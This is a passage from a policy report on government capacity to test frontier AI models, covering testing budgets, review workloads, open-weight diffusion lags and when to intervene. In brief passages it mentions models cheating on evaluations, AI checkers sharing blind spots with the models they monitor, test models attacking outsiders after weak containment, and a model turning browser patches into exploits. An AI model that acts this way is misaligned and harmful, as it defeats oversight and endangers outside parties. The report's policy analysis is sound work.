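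That job needs fewer people, but they are harder to find. IFP (the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank) based its estimate of what CAISI needs on a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale. Overheads bring the cost of each person to about $350,000 a year. Senior researchers would have to be paid above the scale, which the law permits in some cases. The $10 million that Congress gave CAISI for 2026 would pay for 28 people at $350,000 each, with nothing left for computers.

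A government can evidently hire a strong team. UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff, and some of its leaders came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the British intelligence agency GCHQ.

CAISI has had trouble keeping a director. Officials reportedly pushed out Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, after four days, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). His successor, Chris Fall, expanded the centre's testing agreements with companies in May but resigned after a few months. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, says the centre has had no permanent leader since. The head of NIST, its parent body, is also its acting director. The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

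### What testing costs

IFP priced two versions of CAISI. The cheaper one would run basic tests on new American and foreign models for the most serious risks, such as hacking and weapons, but would have little time for companies or foreign partners. The fully equipped one could do all the work assigned to the centre in the government's 2025 AI Action Plan. Rep. Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to establish CAISI in law, thinks it probably needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

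| Testing body | Money per year |
|---|---|
| CAISI, 2026 appropriation | $10 million |
| CAISI, 2026, including a loan from a federal technology fund | $15 million |
| CAISI, White House request for 2027 | $27 million |
| CAISI, cheaper version (IFP) | $26 million |
| CAISI, fully equipped (IFP) | $84 million |
| UK AISI, implied by ABC News | About $80 million |

These are small sums for a government. IFP points out that $84 million would buy one F-35 fighter. They are also small for a developer. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to Project Glasswing alone, ten times CAISI's appropriation. Britain is about to move further ahead. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for UK AISI in October. Even if that increase were spread over five years, each year's share would be about three times CAISI's whole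 appropriation.

The White House request would also pay for 34 new AI posts at NIST, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). If most of them went to CAISI, they could double its staff. The same request cuts NIST's total budget by 53.8%, though about two-thirds of that cut comes from removing one-time projects that Congress had added for 2026. Excluding those projects, the account that funds NIST's laboratories would shrink by about 14%. This still weakens IFP's suggestion to move money to CAISI from elsewhere in that account.

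IFP's higher estimate may be too low. It assumes that CAISI can build its tests early and use them for many years before they need major updates, which would free the people who built them for other work. If other tests become outdated as quickly as UK AISI's Zero Energy range did, those people will have to keep updating or replacing them.

The United States can spend more on testing than CAISI's budget. The NSA, which decides which models are covered, has a secret budget that is certainly far larger. But the NSA specializes in breaking into and defending computers, so it would be little help in judging whether a model could assist with a biological weapon. IFP expects CAISI to build tests for that risk with other agencies, such as the Department of Energy and the Department of Homeland Security.

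### The limits on CAISI

A testing body also needs permission to use its results. On June 9 the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government implemented the executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* noted that the newspaper relied on unnamed sources.

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to two White House officials about it on June 26, asking them to let CAISI keep working alongside the NSA and publish as much as possible (Budd 2026). He argued that published tests help outside researchers, and that CAISI had warned businesses about security flaws in DeepSeek's models. He cites the Journal for the instruction, so his letter does not independently confirm it. But CAISI did stop publishing, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

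The timing was odd because the White House's April budget request to Congress had included $5 million for CAISI's work on "research and publishing of evaluations of frontier models".

CAISI can test models just as well without publishing its results, and a report that explains how to get around a safeguard should stay private until the developer has fixed the problem. But other testers can't learn from results they can't see, and nobody outside the government can tell whether CAISI is doing good work. Withholding results may also hurt recruitment, since researchers who accept lower pay in government often want to publish.

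Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politics will now influence its findings, while others think a closer connection to the president could bring it attention and money. The published budget will not show which of these happens.

### How many models would be in review at once

Companies are moving faster than they were when governments set up these bodies. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, the independent evaluator METR used internal company data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. If that holds, a 30-day review now covers as much progress as a 60-day review did before. METR thinks most of the speed-up probably comes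 from AI helping with the research. The estimate covers one company, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Developers also release new models more often. Google released Gemini 4 Neon on November 18, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

A simple formula shows what this does to a reviewer's workload:

models in review = arrivals per week × weeks per review

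If six developers each release a model every eight weeks, officials receive 0.75 models a week. When each review takes 30 days, or about 4.3 weeks, they have about 3 models in review at any time. If all six developers released models at Google's recent rate, officials would receive 3.4 a week and have about 15 in review.

This is an illustration, not a forecast. Many releases are small or cheap versions of existing models, and the executive order covers only releases that pass its threshold for hacking ability. The table shows how much this limit matters.

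| Each developer releases | Arrivals per week | In review, if all are covered | In review, if one in four is covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model every eight weeks | 0.75 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| Four models every seven weeks | 3.4 | 14.7 | 3.7 |

If each review took five people working full time, the busiest case would need about 73 testers. At IFP's cost per person, that would be about $26 million a year, nearly all the money the White House has requested for CAISI. UK AISI could perhaps staff this today, though it would have to drop most of its research. If reviews covered one model in four, 18 or 19 people would be enough.

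These figures are averages, and releases tend to bunch together. Anthropic and OpenAI released three models between them on September 22. A review team that can only just keep up with the average rate will fall behind in a week like that.

People outside the government might not see a backlog. The American review lasts at most 30 days and cannot stop a release, so overworked officials would test each model less thoroughly or skip some. Under a licensing law, the same staff shortage would delay releases, and companies would complain loudly. To judge whether a voluntary review is keeping up, an outsider would therefore need to know how many hours of testing each model received.

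Officials can shorten the queue without hiring anyone. Ten-day reviews would cut the queue in the busiest case from about 15 models to 5. Officials could also screen every model quickly and keep the long review for those that do something new, or test only what has changed since the developer's last version. The danger is that a small update sometimes adds a large new ability.

### Ways to add testing capacity

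UK AISI is the best evidence that governments can keep up. Few private organisations could have matched its tests of AI models' safeguards and hacking ability.

Britain's institute has kept up in skill but has not always had access to the models. When Anthropic held back Mythos 5.1 from the institute, Britain had no easy way to insist on access. The United States is in a stronger position because the leading companies are American and Anthropic has promised it early access and a share of computing power for testing, though it has far fewer civilian testers. A government that wants to copy the British model needs to secure both staff and access, and a small country without frontier developers may find access harder to secure.

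Borrowing people who already work for the state is quicker than hiring, and Liu suggests it in a proposal for the Federation of American Scientists. The federally funded research centres she proposes using also include ones run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. She concedes that another assessor adds time and cost, but considers this manageable because the centres are already set up for such work.

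Under the queue formula, every extra week of review adds 3.4 models to the queue at the faster release rate, so the centres would have to work at the same time as the agencies rather than before them. The centres have experience in cybersecurity and AI, but it is unclear how many of their staff could get the most out of a frontier model, and they would compete with CAISI for the same scarce specialists.

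Private companies can help too. In October, Scale AI published DualChem, a test of the chemistry risks that models pose, through a partnership with CAISI (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). Meta, which develops large models, bought 49% of Scale in 2025. This conflict of interest is tolerable for a test that government scientists can inspect and run themselves, but it would be much more serious if Scale decided which models were safe.

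Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats, gets £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. The credits let the lab do far more work, but it may have to cut back if either company loses interest. The government will also be negotiating with both companies over testing while the lab relies on their credits.

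Governments could also get help from independent evaluators such as METR. METR's November assessment shows that a private group can get more access to a company than most officials do, but the company still chose what the public could read. Like UK AISI, METR depends on the developer's consent. A government could use its legal powers to get access and then pay such a group to do the evaluation.

AI could take over much of the testing. Running a test is already cheap, and IFP budgets computing power at only 8% of its base staff and overhead costs. Most of the work is designing tests and reading hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to see whether the model cheated or the question was faulty. AI models can help with both, and they can read every transcript when people have time for only a few.

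The most capable AI models for testing come from the companies whose models are being tested. If a new model and the model checking it share a blind spot, the government will miss the problem and still get a reassuring report. Officials can reduce this risk by using models from several developers and having people check a random sample of the results. They also need to contain the tests properly, which UK AISI failed to do in July when its models attacked outsiders. AI will probably let a small team do more, but the team will still need to understand what the AI has done.

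### Whether capacity follows a mandate

Supporters of participation often reply that governments lack capacity because nobody has given them the job, and that no agency hires model testers before it has models to test. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* makes a version of this argument. It says the federal government failed to foresee the growth of AI because it lacked the staff, mandate and technical capacity, and it recommends that Congress give CAISI legal authority, more money and protection from political turnover.

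The Tech Force offers some evidence that a government can keep pace, since it grew from 10 people to 500 in about six months once its hiring process was working. CAISI's history suggests otherwise. The AI Action Plan gave it a long list of tasks in July 2025, but the plan was not legally binding and brought no budget. Most of CAISI's extra money in 2026 came from a loan that predates the plan. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told Congress in January that CAISI could benefit from more resources, but its appropriation was still $10 million in November. The June executive order set tight deadlines but also came without dedicated funding.

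A mandate without funding does not give an agency the capacity to carry it out, at least not within a year. A funded mandate might, but Congress has not tried one. Until it does, the safest approach is to give an agency duties that match the staff it already has. If an agency must review every covered model but can properly test only one in three, companies and the public will assume that someone has checked the rest.

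### Computing power and a state-built model

Building a frontier model is a much harder test of a government's capacity. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) describes a dataset of 500 AI supercomputers assembled for the research group Epoch AI. Companies' share of the computing power in that dataset rose from about 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025. The dataset covers only an estimated 10–20% of the world's total, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the shift toward company ownership is hard to doubt. Governments and universities used to own many of the best machines for this work and now own few of them.

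A rich country could reverse this if it chose to. Epoch AI's *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (2025) estimates that by the end of 2027 the United States could train a model with about 10,000 times the computing power used for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. This assumes spending of roughly $240 billion a year, the same share of national income as the Apollo programme received at its peak.

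That is an estimate of what would be physically and financially possible, and it assumes that the government could gather chips and electricity that companies also want. Besides money, the project would need researchers who know how to train such a model. Most of them work for the companies, and the project would have to hire them much faster than the Tech Force hired its first 60 people.

Governments have not yet come close to keeping pace with frontier AI development. No state laboratory had produced a frontier model by December 2026. Switzerland's public universities trained Apertus on a national supercomputer. It was a serious technical project, but its developers aimed for openness and wide language coverage and compared it mainly with other open models.

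State investment in a private company has a better record. The AI Security Institute placed two open models only months behind the frontier on hacking. One was GLM-5.2, from Zhipu, which is partly state-funded. The other was DeepSeek V4-Pro, from a company that grew out of a private hedge fund, so the result is not evidence that state money helped.

A government can test developers' frontier models without building its own. If a developer gives it access, it can run the tests on the developer's computers or on rented ones. The weakness of state laboratories is a good reason not to rely on a national project, but governments can still test models despite it.

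### Protecting the developers

Governments have their greatest starting advantage in security. They already run counter-intelligence services and vet people for secret work, and Budd describes the NSA's cybersecurity expertise as world-class. The workload is also manageable. When Google made four releases in seven weeks, testers had four new models to assess, while officials protecting Google's weights still had the same company to secure.

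The state's slowness could still hinder its participation. AI companies hire quickly, and a government that takes months to bring on its own engineers might take as long to vet a company's. Faster AI-driven attacks will also strain government security teams, which have to keep their methods current with the same limited supply of specialists.

Agencies need access to the latest models to do this well. IFP reports that the cybersecurity agency CISA did not have Claude Mythos Preview weeks after Anthropic announced it. Britain has since set aside £70 million for a centre that will use AI to look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure and the wider economy. Getting new models in time will matter at least as much to that centre as its budget.

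## Choosing when to step in

A new technology is easy to change, but officials who act early have to guess what harm it will do. If they wait until they know, it may have spread too far for them to control, because businesses and habits depend on it and changing it is slow and expensive. The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, and it became known as Collingridge's dilemma. He recommended decisions that would be easy to reverse if they turned out to be wrong.

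Deciding when to step in is especially hard with frontier AI. Winter and Bullock point out in *Radical Optionality* that earlier technologies took decades to go from breakthrough to widespread use, while AI capabilities advance within months. Rules written too early may stifle useful work or lock in bad definitions. Waiting is also risky, because nobody can recall the weights of a dangerous model once its developer has published them. The time governments have to decide therefore depends on how long a new capability takes to become widely available.

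### Buying time to prepare

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes two kinds of target for AI policy. A frontier target covers whichever models are most capable at the time, which few organisations can afford to build, so officials can keep track of them. A fixed-capability target covers one dangerous ability, such as helping a novice hack the power grid. That ability gets cheaper to reproduce every year, so officials have to watch more and more people. Most misuse is the second kind, since a terrorist only needs a model that is good enough for the task.

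Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking until the traces in the soil of a large plot of land were enough. Inspectors would have to watch every big landowner. She expects that a permanent effort to contain dangerous AI models would likewise become more intrusive as it became less effective.

Toner would use the diffusion lag as an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Governments can lengthen the buffer by delaying a capability's spread, or by forecasting the capability so that preparation starts before the first model has it. OpenAI had already reported that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, and Toner took this as a sign that the buffer for biology had begun.

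*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) likewise urges governments to put more effort into adaptation alongside restrictions on models. Some defences keep working after a capability has spread. If companies that make synthetic DNA screen their orders, someone with a dangerous model and good instructions still can't easily get the material.

Software defences depend more on speed. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 test of the open-weight model GLM-5.3 on security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned the fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. Defenders who use the buffer to find flaws therefore also have to shorten the time between writing a fix and installing it.

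Barnett and Scher doubt that defence can keep up, because biological weapons look much easier to make than to defend against. Toner still prefers her strategy to indefinite restriction, though she concedes that it could fail if several new threats arrived at once, or if someone found a technique that suddenly made models already in circulation much better at hacking.

### Why leaders stay ahead while capabilities spread

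Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why a dangerous ability can spread while the leading companies keep their lead. Better chips give a developer more computing operations per dollar, and better algorithms give a more capable model per operation. In the paper's notation, a developer that invests *i* dollars gets a model with performance *p*:

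p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here f_h converts dollars into operations and f_a converts operations into performance. As both functions improve over time, a given level of performance becomes cheaper, so more developers can reach it (the access effect). A given budget also buys more performance, so the biggest spenders move further ahead (the performance effect). Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of nearly fourfold a year, but by then the largest developers had moved on to much harder problems.

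Dangerous capabilities will usually appear first at a few large developers. Pilz and colleagues conclude that overseeing those developers can address the most severe risks, at least for a time. The developers' lead also helps defenders, who can use a stronger model to find flaws before attackers with weaker models do.

A lead in AI capability protects less when extra capability is of little use to an attacker. Once a model can reliably break into a poorly defended hospital network, an attacker gains little from a better model. A lead also protects less where attack is easier than defence. Even a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model. Pilz and colleagues want governments to respond early to capabilities of this kind.

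### How long until a smaller budget is enough

Suppose that training a model with some capability costs *C* today, and that the cost falls by a factor of *r* each year. After *t* years it is C/r^t. Setting this equal to a smaller budget *B* and solving for *t* gives the wait until a developer with that budget can train such a model:

t = ln(C/B) / ln(r)

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single capability scale. Its central estimate is that the computing power needed to train a model of a given capability falls about sixfold a year. If cost falls at the same rate, a model that cost $1 billion to train could be matched for $10 million about 2.6 years later (ln(100)/ln(6)).

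The estimate is very uncertain because it depends on how much capability a developer gains from extra computing power, which Ho and colleagues measured in only three families of Meta's LLaMA models. Plausible rates range from no fall in cost to a fiftyfold fall each year. If the cost didn't fall, a smaller developer would never catch up. The table shows how long a smaller developer would wait at the central and fastest rates, starting from a cost of $1 billion.

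| Smaller developer's budget | Cost falls sixfold a year | Cost falls fiftyfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 5 months | 2 months |
| $100 million | 15 months | 7 months |
| $10 million | 2.6 years | 14 months |
| $1 million | 3.9 years | 21 months |

The sixfold figure leaves out falling hardware prices. Pilz and colleagues cite evidence that the computing power a dollar buys doubles roughly every two years. Including that trend would make the annual fall about 8.5-fold and cut the wait for the $10 million developer to about 2.2 years.

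In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* gave a faster rate, about 13-fold a year, but for the cost of getting a given benchmark score from a model, not the cost of training one. It would be a mistake to use this rate in the formula, where it would give a wait of 1.8 years, because a company can offer cheaper answers without making it any easier for a rival to train a similar model. The fall in running costs is also hard to summarise in one number. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that range from about threefold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance.

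Running costs still matter for misuse because they limit how many attacks a criminal can afford. UK AISI estimated that a long run on one of its simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model didn't get as far. Cheap hardware is also often enough to run a capable model. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less.

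A criminal with a good home computer doesn't have to wait years for training costs to fall if somebody with far more money trains a similar model and publishes the weights.

### Why well-funded followers need only months

A follower that can spend half as much as the leader needs about five months to catch up at the sixfold rate. Measurements of real open-weight models give similar lags. The newest come from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which counts the days open models took to reach earlier frontier scores. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* does the same for hacking, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers both general ability and hacking.

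| Source and date | Open-weight model | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best models since January | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 93 days |
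| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | General | 177 days |

The choice of test explains some of the spread. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public ones but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. CAISI found a similar discrepancy with GLM-5.2. Zhipu, which developed the model, placed it between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but it scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test that CAISI had written.

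The gap shows no clear trend. UK AISI found that the hacking gap had narrowed since 2025, while Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the general gap had widened slightly between October and May. A cautious government would plan for a hacking gap of about four months and not rely on a longer one.

Most of these figures measure the lag from a frontier model's public release. The developer and any defenders with early access have the model before then, so their buffer can be longer than the published lag. Testing before release also adds time.

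The decline in the computing power needed to train a model doesn't seem to fully explain how quickly followers catch up. Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.5 less than six months after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Epoch AI scored their capabilities at 148 and 150, a difference within the margin of error, but estimates that GPT-5 took about 11 times as much computing power to train. If the computing power needed fell sixfold a year, Moonshot should have taken about 16 months to make up that elevenfold difference. Even if it fell fiftyfold a year, Moonshot should have taken about seven months. This is a rough check because Epoch AI labels its computing figure for GPT-5 speculative.

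Distillation, in which a follower trains its model on a stronger model's answers, is one likely reason for the difference. The follower pays for the answers and its own training, but not for the failed experiments that the leader ran before finding a good method. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their calculation because distillation distorts the link between computing power and capability, so the sixfold rate doesn't include its effect. Followers also learn from published research and hire people who have worked at leading companies. It is unclear how much each contributes.

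Distillation may copy some abilities better than others. Kimi K3 did much worse than leading American models at writing exploits, and The Decoder suggested that distillation might be the reason. If a frontier model refuses to write exploits, a developer distilling it gets few examples to train on. Safeguards on hosted models might then slow the spread of hacking skills as well as stopping individual customers. But the evidence is mixed, because GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier on hacking than on general ability, the opposite of what one would expect if distillation copied hacking skills poorly.

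### What a mistake costs

A government can set a capability threshold for stepping in, prepare powers and hold them in reserve, wait for an incident, or join in when training starts. With any of these approaches, it could respond to a false alarm or miss a real danger.

| When the government acts | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a missed alarm |
|---|---|---|
| A model passes a capability threshold | Customers and defenders wait for a model that was safe to release | A dangerous model goes on sale, or its weights become public for good |
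| Powers exist in advance, but officials hold them back | Taxpayers fund staff and systems that turn out to be unnecessary | Officials could have acted but nothing prompted them to |
| An incident has happened | Officials misread an attack and restrict the wrong model | People suffer the first attack, and other attackers may already have the model |
| Training begins | Testers spend months on a harmless model and slow its developer down | Officials miss the danger, and their presence reassures everyone else |

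A simple comparison shows how sure officials should be before they act. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *F* the cost of acting on a false alarm, and *M* the harm that acting would prevent if the danger were real. Acting is better on average when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which means when

p > F / (F + M)

If the harm would be 19 times as bad as a false alarm, officials should act whenever the chance of harm is above 5%. Weak evidence can justify asking a developer for another week of tests, because that is a small burden, but withdrawing a model from every customer requires much stronger evidence.

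*M* includes only the harm that the action would prevent. As open-weight models catch up, restricting a hosted model prevents less harm, so the case for restricting it gets weaker even though the danger has grown. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* raises a related objection. Stopping the spread of nuclear weapons took a treaty, an inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and it was at least somewhat enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium. Trying to stop the spread of AI models could require as much effort and achieve far less.

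### Capability thresholds

Under a capability threshold, officials decide in advance which test result will lead to which action. The American category of "covered frontier model" is an example, though crossing its threshold leads only to a voluntary review. Thresholds make decisions more predictable and give officials less room to favour one company. But a test can miss a danger nobody thought to include, and a model may pass or fail by a narrow margin.

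Ho and colleagues show that a good alarm is hard to set, even for a simpler question. They tested whether their capability scale could detect a sudden doubling in the pace of AI progress. In simulations, detection usually took two to three months. When progress had not sped up, the method raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average.

Suppose officials ran this check 100 times and progress had really accelerated in 10 of those cases. Even if the method caught all 10, it would raise about 34 false alarms among the other 90, so fewer than one alarm in four would be real. An alarm would therefore justify extra testing but not a shutdown, which fits Ho and colleagues' advice to treat an alarm as a reason to investigate. Detection would also use up two or three months of a lag that may last only four.

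The same method can miss a real change. Applied to historical data, it detected that progress sped up by a factor of 1.95 in April 2024. An alarm set at twofold would not have gone off, although the models that followed included the first reasoning models, an important advance. Officials could reduce this problem by setting several thresholds, with closer testing at the lowest and restrictions only at the highest.

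A threshold also has to cover the right models. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the White House framework reportedly leaves out open models. Failing to flag a dangerous model does the most harm when the model is open, so the threshold should be lower for weights about to become public than for a hosted model.

### Building powers before using them

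Winter and Bullock's "radical optionality" means preparing to regulate without yet regulating heavily. Governments would protect employees who warn officials about risks, build up testing staff, share information with allies and require developers to report on their models. Legal definitions would be easy to update, and developers would get voluntary standards for protecting model weights. They argue that agencies take so long to build that governments can't wait for certainty before starting.

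This approach comes closest to Collingridge's own advice. If the danger never arrives, the government has mainly lost money, probably less than a single successful attack would cost. Winter and Bullock say the burden on companies would be negligible. That seems right for whistleblower protections but optimistic for mandatory testing, which is also among their options. A later government may also be tempted to abuse the unused powers, and developers might rush to release models before officials start using those powers.

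Barnett and Scher propose a more ambitious version, an "Off Switch" consisting of the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI development worldwide. They argue that even people who disagree about whether to halt should want the ability to do so. An international halt would need far more than testing staff, including ways to monitor computing power in other countries, so preparing for it would cost more and take longer.

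Neither proposal settles when officials should use the powers they have built. They still need thresholds, or some other agreed reason to act.

### Waiting for an incident

Waiting until after an attack gives officials the best evidence, because they can study how the attacker used the model. The public is also more likely to accept strict measures then. Waiting is tolerable for small, recoverable harms, such as a new kind of fraud that a company can block after the first cases. It is reckless for biological weapons, because the first attack could be catastrophic.

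An incident is also a late signal, because at least one attacker already has the capability by then. If that attacker used an open-weight model, officials can only strengthen defences and pursue the attacker. Governments that wait without preparing may have to improvise, as the US government did when it shut down Fable 5 in June 2026.

Governments often get some warning before an incident. In April 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI capable of crippling governments and businesses was months away, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026). A government that waited for an attack before acting would have wasted the time to prepare that this warning gave it.

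### Taking part from the start of training

If officials join a project when training begins, they can test early versions of the model, check how well the developer protects the weights, and prepare defences before the model is finished. For biological risks, where defences take months or years to prepare, this extra warning is worth more than another week of review before release.

Officials would have to choose which projects to join before knowing what the models could do. The most obvious guide is the planned amount of computing power, but a threshold based on it would soon be out of date. If the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold each year, a threshold that covers a dangerous model today would have to fall to a thirty-sixth of its level within two years to cover an equally capable one. A threshold set at Epoch AI's compute estimate for GPT-5 would have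 missed Kimi K2.5, which was almost as capable. Lowering the threshold every year would bring in more and more developers, as Toner's argument about fixed capabilities implies.

Early participation is most useful at the few companies likely to produce a dangerous capability first. Governments can't join a foreign developer's project if the developer refuses to cooperate, and most don't have enough staff to participate early. A government with few testers would do better to join the projects most likely to advance biological capabilities, and to step in on hacking only when a model crosses a capability threshold, because defenders can do more with a few months' notice of a hacking threat than of a biological one.

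## Whether strict misuse rules could speed up development

Governments adopt misuse rules partly to gain time to prepare. Some critics think strict rules could leave them less time, because the state, AI companies and rival countries would respond in ways that speed up development. If so, dangerous capabilities would arrive sooner, and researchers would have less time to work on misalignment.

The argument has three steps. First, a government treats frontier AI as a security threat and imposes strict rules against misuse. Second, the rules change what officials, developers or foreign governments want to do. Third, their responses speed up development by more than the rules slow it down. The third step is the hardest to establish, because almost every rule takes up some of a developer's time and staff.

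"Speeding up" can also mean several things. Capability research speeds up when the best models improve more each month. Release speeds up when customers get a finished model sooner, even if research continues at the same pace. A race between states intensifies when each government spends more or takes greater risks to get ahead of the other. The table shows which of these each proposed mechanism would affect and how strong the evidence was in December 2026.

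| Mechanism | What it would speed up | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The state becomes a customer and sponsor | Research and a race between states | The US government is hurrying to use AI, but misuse rules did not clearly cause this |
| Defenders need the strongest model first | Research | Defenders have received early access, with no sign that it sped up research |
| Safeguards remove a reason to hold back | Release | Seen once, with a company's own safeguards |
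| Compliance costs favour the largest firms | Research | Argued from other industries |
| Developers hurry before rules start | Release | Argued, with mixed evidence from energy markets |
| Work moves abroad | A race between states | Argued from invented scenarios |

### What Tabarrok argued

Tabarrok argues against AI regulation because he expects it to help the most dystopian uses gain ground relative to the rest. This is a weaker claim than that rules speed up development overall. He blames short election cycles, military rivalry and the rewards governments get for helping small, well-organised groups.

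Tabarrok's main example is nuclear technology. Governments strictly regulated civilian use while racing one another to build bombs. He expects that rules for AI companies would likewise not stop armed forces from adopting AI, and that governments would train larger models themselves.

The nuclear case shows that a state can slow civilian development of a technology while speeding up military development. It does not show that one caused the other, since the superpowers wanted bombs regardless of how they regulated power stations. AI also differs because armed forces now depend heavily on models that companies build for ordinary customers, so rules that slow commercial research would probably slow military AI too.

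Tabarrok also argues that politicians redirect safety campaigns to other ends. The environmental movement of the 1970s won the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their projects. He says it now has exemptions for oil and gas but not for solar or wind farms. He sees the same tendency in a 2023 hearing where Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Sam Altman's warning that superhuman AI threatened humanity's existence. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have meant AI's effect on jobs. When a critic replied that campaigners could ask for specific rules, Tabarrok accepted the point but warned that fear of AI would still increase support for bad policies.

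Daniel Kokotajlo defends regulation by comparing it to surgery on a patient who will probably die without it. He said he had thought the most likely outcome was regulatory capture, in which companies gain control of the rules. He left OpenAI partly because he feared that rules based on model tests would spare the large companies that most needed to pause.

His minimum proposal would therefore only require developers to tell the public what their internal systems can do, and to publish a document explaining which goals and limits those systems are supposed to have and why anyone should believe they have them. These requirements would make a secret AGI project much harder to run and give a government little excuse to sponsor one.

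Richard Ngo was not persuaded, arguing that people who expect catastrophe should be especially careful not to make things worse, and that governments might be worse at alignment than companies. Another commenter, cousin_it, asked why anyone would trust companies that care only about the next quarter's profit. Tabarrok replied that companies do care about the future, because it affects what they are worth today. A retiring farmer, for instance, will not ruin his soil if he wants a good price for the farm. But this does not help much with misuse, because most of the harm from an AI-assisted attack falls on people who own no part of the developer.

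### The state as customer and sponsor

Once officials see AI as a security matter, they are likely to want the best models for their own soldiers and spies. Critics infer that they will then give AI companies money, computing power and political support, and that research will speed up.

The best evidence is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, three days after the order that set up the voluntary review. It directs security agencies to give their staff access to the most advanced models "without delay". It gave the agencies 120 days to change how they buy AI, and gave officials 90 days to plan how agencies would get enough computing power, including new high-security facilities.

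The memo also instructs agencies to guard frontier models and their data centres from foreign adversaries, according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). Agencies are to offer willing companies threat intelligence, help with vetting staff and joint security research. A developer that accepts this help gets better protection and a closer relationship with the government, a customer that wants its next model quickly.

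This is the combination critics predicted, but the memo is weak evidence that misuse rules cause acceleration. It is mostly about using existing models. It also promises to speed up the "development and use" of AI for national security, but its computing plans depend on money that Congress would have to provide. Its stated purpose is an advantage over adversaries, and it does not mention criminals or terrorists. The administration could have issued the same memo even if nobody had proposed a misuse rule.

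The Trump administration, however, removed rules because it expected agencies to move faster without them. In the memo, it blamed earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy", and according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, the memo revoked some of President Biden's restrictions.

A state also has to add a lot of money to change the pace of research. OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors in September (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). A contract for office software would make little difference to a company raising that much, but a national project on the scale of the Apollo programme could make a large difference, particularly if private investors had lost interest.

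### Defence with the strongest model

Another version of the argument is that if attackers will soon have good hacking models, defenders need better ones first, so a government worried about misuse should want frontier AI to advance as fast as possible.

Project Glasswing supports the premise well, but defenders benefited because they got an existing model before attackers did. A government can repeat that with early access, without asking anyone to finish the next model sooner. The June memo itself describes a "capability gap" between the models available to the public and those available to security staff, so agencies could gain a lot by catching up with what is already on sale.

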